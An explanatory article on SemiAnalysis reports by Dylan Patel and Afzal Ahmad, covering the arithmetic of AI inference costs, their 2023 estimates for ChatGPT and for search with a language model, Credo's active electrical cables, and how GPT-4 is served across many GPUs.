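# Afzal Ahmad's SemiAnalysis reports on the cost of running AI

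## What Ahmad published and how the cost of running a model arises

Afzal Ahmad writes for SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on computer chips and artificial intelligence from the research firm of the same name. In 2022 and 2023, Ahmad shared the byline on at least seven of its reports with the firm's founder, Dylan Patel. Four of them, from February to May 2023, cover the business of running AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT: what the computing costs, what hardware it needs and whether anyone can keep a lead in it.

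Patel is the firm's chief executive and chief analyst. According to SemiAnalysis' page *Dylan Patel*, the firm has grown since 2020 from a solo venture into a team. SemiAnalysis says its newsletter has more than 180,000 subscribers. Much of the firm's business is now consulting and data for institutional clients. Its products include a model of the economics of serving AI, from the chips used to the text they produce. The reports with Ahmad date from when the firm was smaller. All four from 2023 are paid posts. Anyone can read the openings, but some of the estimates are behind the newsletter's paywall.

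Little else about Ahmad is public. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Ahmad as a SemiAnalysis author, without the short self-description that some of the others provide. There is also no public record of how Patel and Ahmad divided the work, so credit for the joint reports belongs to both.

### The reports and their authors

Patel and Ahmad signed these four reports in 2023:

- *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, 9 February 2023: an estimate of what ChatGPT costs to run, and of what Google would pay if a similar model answered every search.
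- *Peeling The Onion's Layers*, 13 February 2023: a sequel on the parts of a search engine and the places where language models might fit into them.
- *Thick Cables, Thin Margins*, 15 February 2023: a report on the cables inside server racks and on Credo, a company that sells them.
- *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, 4 May 2023: a leaked memo by a Google researcher on open-source AI, with a note from Patel and Ahmad that they disagree with it.

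Three earlier joint reports, from the end of 2022, are about chip manufacturing. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (30 November) disputes the long-term forecasts of ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. *Samsung Backstabs The DRAM Cartel* (8 December) is about Samsung's refusal to join other memory makers in cutting spending. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum* (21 December) is about whether the newest production process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made economic sense, given that smaller circuits had begun to cost more.

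Ahmad was Patel's only co-author on the twenty posts in the SemiAnalysis archive from 3 November 2022 to 27 January 2023. Patel signed seventeen of them alone and three with Ahmad. From mid-July to mid-August 2022, Patel had signed every post alone. The May 2023 memo is the latest known joint report by Patel and Ahmad. From December 2023 to April 2024, the co-authors at SemiAnalysis were other people, including Daniel Nishball and Myron Xie. By spring 2025, as many as nine people signed a single report, and Ahmad was not among them.

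Ahmad appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or AI policy. The joint reports cover costs, supply and business strategy, and the opinions in the leaked memo are those of its author at Google.

Several SemiAnalysis reports on related subjects are not by Ahmad, though they are easy to confuse with the joint work. Patel and Gerald Wong wrote the 10 July 2023 report on GPT-4, the large model that OpenAI had released that March. Patel alone wrote *The AI Brick Wall* (24 January 2023), about a practical limit to making language models larger. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (12 April 2023) is by Patel, George Cozma and Wong, as the link to it in *Google OCS Apollo* (2023) shows. Patel also wrote *Google OCS Apollo*, about the optical switches in Google's data centres, alone.

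### What a company pays for when a model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, it computes the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. An answer of several hundred tokens therefore takes several hundred consecutive rounds of computation.

The computation in each round depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Before the public uses the model, the developer sets these numbers through training, a long computation over a great deal of text. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody makes a request.

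Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI much faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, are the accelerators that matter most in the 2023 reports, along with the TPU, which Google designs for itself. Once a company knows what an hour on such a chip costs, the cost of an answer follows from a short formula:

**cost per answer = (chips × price per chip-hour × hours) ÷ answers served in that time**

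A hypothetical company that runs ten chips at $2 per chip-hour pays $20 an hour. If the chips serve 50,000 answers in an hour, each answer costs $20 ÷ 50,000, or 0.04 cents.

The price per chip-hour depends partly on whether a company rents or buys its chips. A company that rents pays the market price, while one that buys has a large capital expenditure on servers and buildings at the start and has to spread it over the years of use. If a chip and its share of a server cost $26,000 and run for three years, or about 26,000 hours, the purchase comes to $1 an hour, before electricity, premises and repairs. The price does not necessarily fall as the chip ages. In March 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. An estimate that uses the price at one date can therefore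 prove too high or too low later.

Most of the difficulty lies in the other half of the formula, the number of answers. To see where the 50,000 comes from, it helps to look inside one of the ten chips. For every round of computation the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory, and this takes time regardless of how many people are waiting. So operators put several requests into a group, called a batch, and let one fetch serve all of them. Suppose that fetching the parameters takes 20 milliseconds and that the arithmetic takes 1 further millisecond for each request in the batch. Then:

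**tokens per second = requests in the batch ÷ (0.020 + 0.001 × requests in the batch)**

With 20 requests in the batch, a round lasts 40 milliseconds and yields 20 tokens, one for each request. Each chip therefore produces 500 tokens per second, and all ten together produce 18 million per hour. If an average answer has 360 tokens (about 1,400 characters, at the four characters per token that Patel and Ahmad assume), the company can serve 50,000 answers an hour.

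In real systems, fetching and arithmetic partly overlap, and a large model has to be split across several chips, which then spend time exchanging results. The invented chip leaves out details like these, but it is enough to show why four things make an answer more expensive.

### Why some answers cost more than others

Longer answers cost more to produce. An answer of 720 tokens takes twice as many rounds as one of 360, so the same chips serve half as many people. The cost can rise faster than the length, because in each round the model also has to take account of all the text so far, and the stored record of that text takes up memory that could have held other requests. Input text also adds to the cost, and Patel and Ahmad warn that search would become more expensive if search engines fed whole web pages to a model before it answered. They also count tokens that the model produces but the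 software does not display.

A model's size affects the cost of every token. A dense model uses all its parameters for each token, so doubling the parameters doubles both the data to fetch and the arithmetic. On the invented chip, a round with 20 requests would then take 80 milliseconds, and output would drop from 500 tokens per second to 250. A mixture of experts avoids part of this increase by using only some of its blocks of parameters for each token. In February 2023, Google introduced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with a lightweight version of its LaMDA model, explaining that the smaller model needed much less computing power and could serve more users. Patel and Ahmad took this as a way to protect Google's profit margins. They found Bard far faster but far less capable than Microsoft's new Bing, which used an OpenAI model, and attributed both differences to the size of the models.

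Idle time also raises the cost of each answer. People ask fewer questions at night than in the afternoon, but a company needs enough chips for the busiest hour, and it pays for all of them around the clock unless it can rent some out or use them for other work. If the ten chips are busy only half the time, they serve 25,000 answers in an average hour, and each answer costs twice as much as it would if the chips were always busy.

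Processing fewer requests at once makes replies faster but raises the cost of each answer. In the example, each user receives 25 tokens per second and waits a little over 14 seconds for the full answer. If the company cuts the batch from 20 requests to 5 to speed this up, a round lasts 25 milliseconds instead of 40, each user receives 40 tokens per second, and the answer is complete in 9 seconds. But the chip now produces only 5 tokens per round, so its output falls from 500 tokens per second to 200. Users wait about a third less, and the company pays two and a half times as much per answer.

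| Case | Answers per hour | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50,000 | 0.04 cents |
| Answers twice as long | 25,000 | 0.08 cents |
| Model twice as large | 25,000 | 0.08 cents |
| Chips idle half the time | 25,000 | 0.08 cents |
| Faster replies (batch of 5) | 20,000 | 0.10 cents |
| All four changes together | 2,500 | 0.80 cents |

The last row matters most when reading an estimate of this type. The four effects multiply, so assumptions that each look modest can together change the result by a factor of twenty. An analyst outside the company usually has to guess all four.

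Two of the effects are both called utilisation, which causes confusion. Utilisation can mean the share of time a chip is in use, so chips that are idle half the time have a utilisation of 50%. It can also mean the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity that goes to useful work. A chip in constant use can still have low utilisation in this second sense, because it spends much of its time fetching parameters. On the invented chip, arithmetic takes 20 of every 40 milliseconds with a batch of 20, but only 5 of every 25 with a batch of 5, so the second kind of utilisation drops from 50% to 20% although the chip is never idle. Patel and Ahmad's cost model includes a separate assumption for each kind.

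The trade-off between speed and cost also explains Patel and Ahmad's advice, in the sequel on search, about which models to use. They would use smaller models for work that must finish while the user waits, such as interpreting the query, and the largest models for work that can take hours, such as scanning and indexing new web pages. The slower work can run in big batches, which keep the chips well occupied.

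The formula leaves out the cost of training, which may not matter much for a popular service. Patel and Ahmad argue that "inference costs far exceed training costs" once a developer deploys a model at any reasonable scale. Whether this is true of a particular model depends on its traffic and its cost per answer. If the invented company had spent $5 million on training and served 50 million answers a day (with many more than ten chips), its total inference spending would equal its training spending after 250 days at 0.04 cents an answer, or in less than two weeks at 0.8 cents.

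## The estimate for ChatGPT and for search with a language model

In their report of 9 February 2023, Patel and Ahmad estimated that ChatGPT cost $694,444 a day in computing hardware, or 0.36 cents per query. They then calculated that Google would pay $36 billion a year if the same model answered every Google search. Four days later they cut the figure to $3 billion, mostly by assuming shorter answers.

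### The cost of ChatGPT

Patel and Ahmad assumed that ChatGPT ran on a dense model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. They put its audience at 13 million people a day, each of whom received 15 responses with an average length of 2,000 tokens. The chips were Nvidia A100 GPUs at $1 per GPU-hour, idle half the time. The published results follow from one another:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
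|---|---|---|
| Responses per day | 13 million × 15 | 195 million |
| Tokens per day | 195 million × 2,000 | 390 billion |
| GPUs | $694,444 ÷ 24 hours ÷ $1 | 28,935 |
| Cost per response | $694,444 ÷ 195 million | 0.36 cents |
| Cost per million tokens | $694,444 ÷ 390,000 | $1.78 |

Patel and Ahmad's calculation requires 28,935 GPUs, but they give 28,936 because the chips come in servers of eight and the total rounds up to 3,617 full servers. They do not state the price per million tokens implied by their figures, but it is the easiest of their results to compare with later ones.

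The free part of the post doesn't give the number of tokens a GPU produces per second, but it can be worked out from the other figures. Spread over 28,936 GPUs and 86,400 seconds, 390 billion tokens a day come to 156 tokens per second per GPU, or 312 while the chip is busy. A dense model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 312 tokens per second require about 109 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion per second for the 8-bit numbers that Patel and Ahmad assumed, so the implied utilisation is about 17% of peak arithmetic speed. Patel and Ahmad describe their utilisation assumption only as twice what FasterTransformer, Nvidia's software for running such models, achieved with a delay of under two seconds.

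The figures agree, which shows only that the arithmetic is sound. Patel and Ahmad guessed the inputs, none of which OpenAI had published, and asked readers to challenge them. As an outside check, they mention a tweet by and an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which they found consistent with their result.

The least plausible input is the average response length of 2,000 tokens. At four characters per token, that is 8,000 characters, or several pages of text. If ChatGPT's replies had averaged 350 tokens, the length Patel and Ahmad soon afterwards found for Bing, the same method would give a cost of about $122,000 a day.

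They also wrote that ChatGPT's inference costs exceeded its training costs "on a weekly basis". At $694,444 a day, inference would cost about $4.9 million a week, so the claim holds only if training cost less than that. With replies of 350 tokens, inference would cost about $850,000 a week, and the claim would be much harder to defend.

### ChatGPT in every search

Patel and Ahmad cited unnamed sources for their starting figure of 320,000 Google searches per second, or about 10.1 trillion a year. Google's search business had revenue of $162.45 billion in 2022, or 1.61 cents per search. Google Services, the division that contains search, YouTube and Android, had an operating margin of 34.15%. If search had the same margin, each query cost 1.06 cents and left a profit of 0.55 cents. A language model that added more than about half a cent to the cost of each query would eliminate that profit.

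ChatGPT's 0.36 cents would have taken about two thirds of it:

**10.1 trillion searches × 0.356 cents = $36 billion a year**

Google's assumed traffic was 142 times ChatGPT's, so by the same scaling it would need 142 times ChatGPT's 28,935 GPUs, or 4.1 million. Patel and Ahmad put the capital expenditure on these servers and their networking at more than $100 billion. Adding this to the $36 billion would count the chips twice, since the price per GPU-hour presumably already covers their purchase. $100 billion over three years is $33 billion a year, which is close to the $36 billion.

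The calculation was a thought experiment. Patel and Ahmad wrote that such a deployment was "never going to happen" and that the calculation ignored all improvements in software and hardware. The opening of the post makes this less clear. The subtitle includes "$30B of Google profit evaporating overnight", and the introduction describes $30 billion passing from Google to the makers of computing equipment "if ChatGPT-like LLMs are deployed into search".

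Patel and Ahmad's argument about competition does not depend on the exact figure. Microsoft had a small share of search, so it had little profit to lose, while Google would have to pay for the new technology across a business it already dominated. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the gross margin of search would fall permanently. Patel and Ahmad also pointed out that revenue per search varies widely between users, and Patel suggested in a tweet that both companies had a reason to give language models only to the users most valuable to advertisers.

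### From $36 billion to $3 billion

In the sequel of 13 February, Patel and Ahmad changed the estimate in three ways. They counted the tokens in 84 answers from Bing and found an average of about 350. They assumed that 20% of searches need no language model, because the 2,000 most common search terms make up 12.2% of all searches and many people type a query only to reach a particular website. Finally, they based the estimate on Google's TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs.

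They published only the combined result, $3 billion, but the first two steps are easy to retrace:

- Shorter answers: $36 billion × 350 ÷ 2,000 = $6.3 billion
- A model in only 80% of searches: $6.3 billion × 0.8 = $5.0 billion

The drop from $5.0 billion to $3 billion implies that the TPUs are about 40% cheaper for the same work. Since the $3 billion is rounded, the assumed saving could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The cost models for particular TPU generations are behind the paywall.

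A saving of that size is plausible, judging by measurements on much newer chips. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, compared Google's Ironwood TPU with Nvidia's B200 on the same open-weight model. With many simultaneous requests, and at the cost they estimate Google pays for its own chips, the TPU produced 77% more tokens per dollar, which makes each token 43% cheaper. For an outside buyer who needs fast replies, the saving was only 19%. Nvidia was ahead when its chips used a coarser 4-bit number format that Ironwood lacks. Google seems to have the kind of advantage that Patel and Ahmad credited it with, though these results don't prove the 2023 figure right.

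The capital expenditure in the sequel is hard to reconcile with the yearly cost. It falls from over $100 billion to about $20 billion, a factor of five, while the yearly cost falls by a factor of twelve. Even spread over five years, $20 billion comes to $4 billion a year, which is more than the yearly cost of $3 billion. The $20 billion includes data-centre buildings, which last longer than chips, and this may explain some of the difference.

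### Large models in the background, small ones in front

Patel and Ahmad thought even the $3 billion version was too simple, because it put a language model into only one part of the search engine. They divide a search engine into four parts: a crawler that finds new pages, an index that stores them, a query processor that picks results, and an ad engine that chooses advertisements. Google already used smaller machine-learning models in all four.

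Patel and Ahmad use PaLM, then Google's most capable language model, to show why large models are unsuited to live queries. Running on 64 TPUs, PaLM could read a 60-token question (about 240 characters) and write a 20-token answer (about 80 characters) in two seconds, about four times as long as an ordinary search takes. The chips ran at only about 35% of their peak arithmetic speed.

Patel and Ahmad would therefore keep the largest models for crawling and indexing. In the crawler, a large model could write descriptions of images and videos that have none. In the index, it could rank and group pages, sort them by topic and remove spam. It could also condense long sources in advance, so that the small model that answers the user has less to read. This would reduce costs because each page is condensed only once, whereas a model that reads the full page during the search has to do so every time.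 They modelled the costs of five types of language model across the four parts, but only subscribers can see those figures.

Patel and Ahmad worried most about advertising. They concluded that the ad engine would have to change more than any other part, and wrote that a ChatGPT-style interface to the web "cannot be monetized effectively". Google earns money when people click on ads at the top of the results page, but if a model's answer takes that place, people read the answer instead. The risk was limited in one respect because, according to Google, 80% of searches showed no ads at the top.

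### How many searches, and how long an answer

In 2025 Google said it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the first figure it had published for its search volume in years. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces the figure to internal data from January 2025. It works out to about 159,000 searches per second, half of what Patel and Ahmad had assumed for 2022. The figure is a lower bound, but Google would be unlikely to say "more than 5 trillion" if the total were 10 trillion. The 2022 volume was probably lower than the 2025 figure, as Google says the number of queries has been growing. From 2016 to 2024, the only official figure was at least 2 trillion a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025). Patel and Ahmad's sources may have counted something else, such as automated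 queries.

With the corrected figure of 5 trillion searches, the $36 billion falls to $17.8 billion and the 4.1 million GPUs to 2 million. The same revenue comes from half as many queries, so each query earns 3.25 cents and leaves a profit of 1.11 cents. ChatGPT's cost of 0.36 cents per query would take a third of that profit instead of two thirds, so the limit of half a cent per query was about half what it should have been.

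However, another input matters more than the number of searches. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the original calculation and keeps the others the same.

| Changed assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None (the estimate of 9 February) | $36 billion |
| $2 per GPU-hour instead of $1 | $72 billion |
| Software only as efficient as FasterTransformer | $72 billion |
| No model in 20% of searches | $29 billion |
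| Chips idle 25% of the time instead of 50% | $24 billion |
| Google's TPUs, 40% cheaper | $22 billion |
| 5 trillion searches a year | $18 billion |
| 350 tokens per answer instead of 2,000 | $6 billion |

Answer length alone changes the result almost sixfold. With Google's search volume and all three changes from the sequel, the cost is about $1.5 billion a year, less than 3% of the search profit that Patel and Ahmad assumed.

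There are also reasons to think that 350 tokens is now too low. Google has since introduced AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, in which users search by conversation. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that queries in AI Mode were three times as long as traditional ones and that a significant share led to a follow-up question. For each follow-up, the model has to process the earlier exchange and generate another answer. Google has not published the number of tokens per answer, so nobody outside the company can complete the calculation for 2026.

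### What a token costs in 2026

SemiAnalysis now measures inference costs by running open-weight models on real chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that a million tokens from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with about 670 billion parameters, cost $0.251 with standard generation. The cost fell to $0.057 with multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them in one pass. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, another large Chinese model, at 100 tokens per second for each user, and measured a cost per million tokens of $0.181 on Ironwood and $0.222 on Nvidia's B200.

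The 2023 figure of $1.78 is 7 to 31 times as high as the 2026 figures, but much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. The 2026 figures are per million *total* tokens, including the text that the model reads, whereas Patel and Ahmad divided their cost by output tokens only. Reading costs less than writing because the chip can process all the input tokens in parallel. Patel and Ahmad also assumed that chips were idle half the time, while the benchmarks leave out idle time. Without it, the 2023 figure would be $0.89.

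The Ironwood test used requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If the whole cost is assigned to the output, $0.181 per million total tokens becomes about $1.63 per million output tokens, close to the 2023 figure. That comparison errs in the other direction and makes Ironwood look too expensive, because processing 8,000 tokens of input takes far more computation than processing a typical ChatGPT question. Patel and colleagues also estimate that one company selling access to DeepSeek R1 pays at most $0.226 per million input tokens and $2.955 per million output tokens, if it uses Nvidia's H200 or something better.

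So it is not clear that an output token from a large model costs less than Patel and Ahmad estimated in 2023. But the cost of a given level of ability has clearly fallen. DeepSeek R1 has almost four times as many parameters as the model they assumed for ChatGPT, and it can reason through problems at length, which no public model did in early 2023. Market prices have also fallen. In *DeepSeek Debrief*, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) note that DeepSeek launched R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens, over 90% below OpenAI's comparable model, and that OpenAI later cut the price of its flagship by 80%. They also warn against comparing models on price per token alone, because a provider can reach almost any price by making users wait longer or limiting how much text the model can take in.

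Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement. In tests by Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The largest gains were at high speeds, which the older chips can reach only by serving very few users at once. Software improvements also helped, doubling output on some chips within months.

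The best evidence for search comes from Google. The company said it had cut the cost of AI Overview queries by 90% in 18 months while doubling the size of the model, according to Search Engine Journal's report on its results for the third quarter of 2024. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported a further cut of more than 30% in the cost of core AI responses since the move to Gemini 3. Google did not give the costs in cents, but a 90% cut would reduce ChatGPT's 0.36 cents to 0.036 cents, about what each answer costs in the $3 billion estimate. Patel and Ahmad had written that Google "cannot deploy these massive models into search". This may have been true in February 2023, but it did not remain true for long.

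### Google's search profits since 2023

Google's accounts so far show no damage to search profits from AI answers. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives search revenue of $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier and 56% above the quarterly average for 2022. These accounts cannot refute the $36 billion estimate, however, because Google never put a 2023-style ChatGPT into every search.

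Alphabet does not publish the profit of search alone, but the profit of Google Services is a reasonable guide. According to Alphabet (2025), the division earned $33.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, after a European fine of $3.5 billion. Its margin was about 39%, compared with 34.15% in 2022. The margin for the third quarter of 2026 has to be estimated. Alphabet's operating income that quarter was $40.6 billion, including $11.1 billion from its cloud business. If its smaller ventures and central costs reduced income by as much as they did a year earlier, Google Services earned about $35 billion, a margin of about 37%.

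Alphabet's capital expenditure has reached a level that looked absurd in 2023. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), which quotes The Register, puts it at $51.4 billion for the third quarter, about two thirds of it for servers and networking equipment. At that rate, nine months of spending on such equipment would cover the $100 billion of hardware in the thought experiment. But much of the equipment serves cloud customers or trains new models, and Alphabet deducts its cost from profit gradually, as the machines age. The margins of 2026 therefore do not yet include the full cost of the chips bought that year.

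The worry about advertising has proved better founded than the one about computing costs. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*). Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed the slowdown partly to AI Mode, where searches earn less than traditional ones. The number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years, but clicks on ads rose by only 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% the day after the results.

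Schindler argues that most AI Mode queries are additional ones that people would not otherwise have made. If so, those queries take no revenue from Google's older search business even when they earn little, although Google still has to pay for the answers. Many AI Mode queries also come before the user has decided what to buy, and Google expects to earn more from them over time. It has begun to show ads in AI Mode outside the United States and, in the United States, to show ads during longer conversations. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, notes that Alphabet has not released enough data to tell how quickly this will close the gap.

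## Connecting and running many chips: the cable report and the GPT-4 report

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so a company that runs them also has to pay for the network between its chips. Patel and Ahmad published *Thick Cables, Thin Margins* on 15 February 2023, two days after their second report on search. It argues that networking costs were growing much faster than processor or memory costs, and that the cables inside server racks had become a large part of the problem.

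### Why copper cables were reaching their limit

A rack is a cabinet of servers with a switch, often at the top, that links them to the rest of the data centre. The cheapest link between a server and the switch is a passive copper cable, plain wire with a plug at each end. The wires form several lanes, and the speed of each lane has risen with each generation of equipment, from 25 to 50 to 100 gigabits per second.

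Faster signals fade over shorter distances because high-frequency current flows mainly near the surface of the wire, which raises the resistance, and because the insulation absorbs more of the signal. This makes ones and zeros harder to distinguish at the receiver. Engineers can compensate with thicker wire, but an AI rack has little room for it. A server with eight A100 GPUs has eight network cards, and a rack holds up to eight such servers, so up to 64 cables must reach the switch. Thick cables obstruct cooling and have to take longer routes, which weaken the signal further.

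Optical fibre is thin and loses almost no signal over a few metres, but each end needs a transceiver, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Patel and Ahmad thought the expense of transceivers was reasonable for links between racks but prohibitive within a rack.

An active electrical cable (AEC) is a compromise between passive copper and optical links. It is a copper cable with a chip in each end that reads the weakened signal, recovers the original bits and sends out a clean copy, so the wires can be thinner or longer. According to Credo's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of the company that pioneered these cables, its AECs reach up to seven metres, take up to 75% less space than passive copper and use up to 50% less power than optical links. These are the seller's own figures, and they are maximums, so the actual savings may be much smaller.

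Patel and Ahmad thought passive copper was still viable. Moving the switch to the middle of the rack shortens the cables, and they cite Andy Bechtolsheim, a founder of Sun and Arista Networks, who always says that passive copper will last one more generation. At the 50-gigabit lanes that Microsoft used for AI, passive cables under three metres long still worked without a noticeable rise in errors, and AECs cost about as much as optical links. They say Microsoft's reason for buying AECs was protection against broken switches.

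### What happens when a switch fails

In the usual design, one switch serves the whole rack, and if it fails, every server in the rack goes offline. Patel and Ahmad illustrate this with Amazon, which they believed put 32 servers in a rack, each with three 64-core processors:

**32 servers × 3 processors × 64 cores = 6,144 cores**

Amazon rents out these cores singly, so one failure could cut off as many as 6,144 customers, though many customers rent more than one core. Patel and Ahmad cite a joint presentation by Microsoft and Credo, according to which 2% of such switches fail within their first three months.

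Credo sold Microsoft an AEC that connects each server to two switches, so that the second can take over if the first fails. If failures are independent, the chance that both switches fail in those three months is 0.04%, compared with 2% for a single switch. That is one rack in 2,500 instead of one in 50. A shared cause, such as a power cut, would make the chance higher. The protection is expensive because the cable costs more than an ordinary optical link and the rack needs a second switch.

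Its value also depends on how often switches break. Patel and Ahmad report that the switches in Microsoft's AI clusters became more reliable, and that Microsoft, which had used AECs there only in low volumes, went back to passive copper and cheaper optics. Some investors and analysts had expected Credo to sell Microsoft alone 500,000 AECs in the year at $200 each, for $100 million, more than half of Credo's revenue in fiscal 2023. "That's not happening," Patel and Ahmad wrote. Their own forecast is behind the paywall.

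### Credo's warning came first

Credo's shares fell 47% on 15 February, from $19.36 to $10.30, but the report did not set off the fall. In a notice to investors dated the day before, *Form 8-K* (2023), Credo announced that its largest customer had reduced its forecast demand. It expected revenue of $30 million to $32 million in the current quarter and flat revenue in the next fiscal year. Analysts had expected $58.3 million for the quarter, according to Mehta and Sriram of Reuters. *Credo crashes on massive guidance cut, prompts several downgrades* (Karaahmetovic, 2023) reported that the shares were already down by more than 40% before the market opened on the 15th.

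The report's text fits this order. Patel and Ahmad complain that Credo "is only alerting investors now", and they added the share prices in an edit. The hour they first posted the report is unknown. They may well have known about Microsoft's change of plan earlier, but they cannot claim to have published a warning before Credo did.

Patel and Ahmad did offer an explanation that Credo had withheld. Credo didn't name the customer. Analysts at the investment bank Cowen believed it was Microsoft, but Reuters could not verify this. Credo said the cut had nothing to do with its own performance and that it would keep its share of the customer's business. Credo's statement is compatible with Patel and Ahmad's account, in which Microsoft no longer needed this kind of cable for this job, but it sounds much less final.

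Patel and Ahmad were right in their short-term claim that the market had overestimated demand. Credo's revenue grew by 73% in fiscal 2023 but only 5% in fiscal 2024.

### Credo's sales since 2023

The report's subtitle, "Future Demand Booming But Active Electrical Cables Are Not The Salvation", makes a broader claim, though it is unclear whose salvation it means. In the text, Patel and Ahmad call AECs "the solution" to the cabling problem, so they probably meant that the cables would not rescue Credo's investors. That claim is hard to defend given Credo's later revenue.

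| Fiscal year (ends around 1 May) | Revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $184 million | +73% |
| 2024 | $193 million | +5% |
| 2025 | $437 million | +126% |
| 2026 | $1,335 million | +206% |

The figure for 2023 comes from Credo's earnings call for that year, and the others from its 2026 annual report. Revenue has since grown to $479.0 million in the quarter to 1 August 2026, according to Credo's *Form 8-K* (2026), and $540.2 million in the following quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Credo Technology Q2 2027* (2026). The latter figure is about 17 times what Credo had forecast for the bad quarter of 2023. Credo's market value was $22.6 billion at the start of December 2026, or roughly $120 a share.

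The "thin margins" in the title have not appeared either, at least for the company as a whole. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 62% in fiscal 2024 to 68% in fiscal 2026.

These figures cover all of Credo's products, including chips for optical links and licences for its designs. Credo does not report AEC revenue separately in its income statement, so the cables' exact share of the growth is uncertain, but it is probably large. Credo attributed its product growth in fiscal 2023 mainly to AECs, and in September 2026 it still called them its flagship. Patel and Ahmad's technical argument also supports this. Passive copper, which performs worse at higher speeds, was good enough for Microsoft at 50 gigabits per lane, but large customers have since moved to 100 and plan to deploy 200 widely in 2027.

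But Credo still depends on a few large customers, the weakness that Patel and Ahmad exposed. One customer accounted for 44% of its revenue in one quarter of fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2026, two customers each accounted for at least 10%, and the ten largest together for about 90%. Another change of plan by one of them could hurt Credo again.

Copper may not keep its place, either. In March 2023, Credo predicted that AECs would become a multi-billion-dollar market within four or five years. It has since hedged by buying DustPhotonics, a developer of optical chips, for $770 million in cash plus shares. It has also demonstrated an optical cable designed to use about 30% less power than comparable copper ones, according to Insider Monkey's *Credo (CRDO)*. If optical links become cheap enough to use inside the rack, the prediction in Patel and Ahmad's subtitle may still come true.

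### Why GPT-4 uses only part of itself

In their February report on search, Patel and Ahmad expected OpenAI's next model architecture to cut costs. Five months later, Patel and Gerald Wong described that architecture in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). They wrote that the problem it had to solve was that dense models become too slow and too expensive to serve as they grow.

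People read about 250 words per minute, and some reach 1,000, so Patel and Wong want a model to generate between 8 and 33 tokens per second. A dense model fetches all its parameters for each token, so a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would have to read 67 terabytes per second to generate 33 tokens per second. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes per second, and Patel and Wong put its practical limit at about 300 billion parameters.

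Training a large dense model is expensive too. Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, estimated the cost at about $300 million for a model with a trillion parameters and $30 billion for one with ten trillion. The cost rises a hundredfold because a model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much text.

A mixture of experts avoids much of this. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which relates a token to the text before it, and a feed-forward block, which usually holds most of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, the layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token.

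Patel and Wong's figures for GPT-4 are behind the paywall, but they leaked within a day. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. The router sends each token to two experts. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million.

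### How 128 GPUs serve one model

At two bytes per parameter, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3.6 terabytes. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model alone takes at least 45 chips. OpenAI reportedly used 128, which leaves room for the stored record of each conversation, and divided the work among them in two ways.

The first is pipeline parallelism. The 128 GPUs form 16 groups of eight, and each group holds seven or eight of the 120 layers. A token passes through the first group, which sends its result to the second, and so on to the sixteenth. The model can't start on the next token of the same answer until the sixteenth group finishes. With only one batch in the pipeline, 15 of the 16 groups would always be idle, so the operator has to run many batches at once.

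Within each group, the GPUs use tensor parallelism. Every large matrix in a layer is too much work for one chip, so each of the eight GPUs multiplies its own slice and they combine the results before going on. They do this in every layer for every token, which requires very fast connections. A standard server also holds eight GPUs, so this traffic can stay inside the server, while the pipeline's lighter traffic goes over the network. The whole arrangement would fill two racks like those in the cable report.

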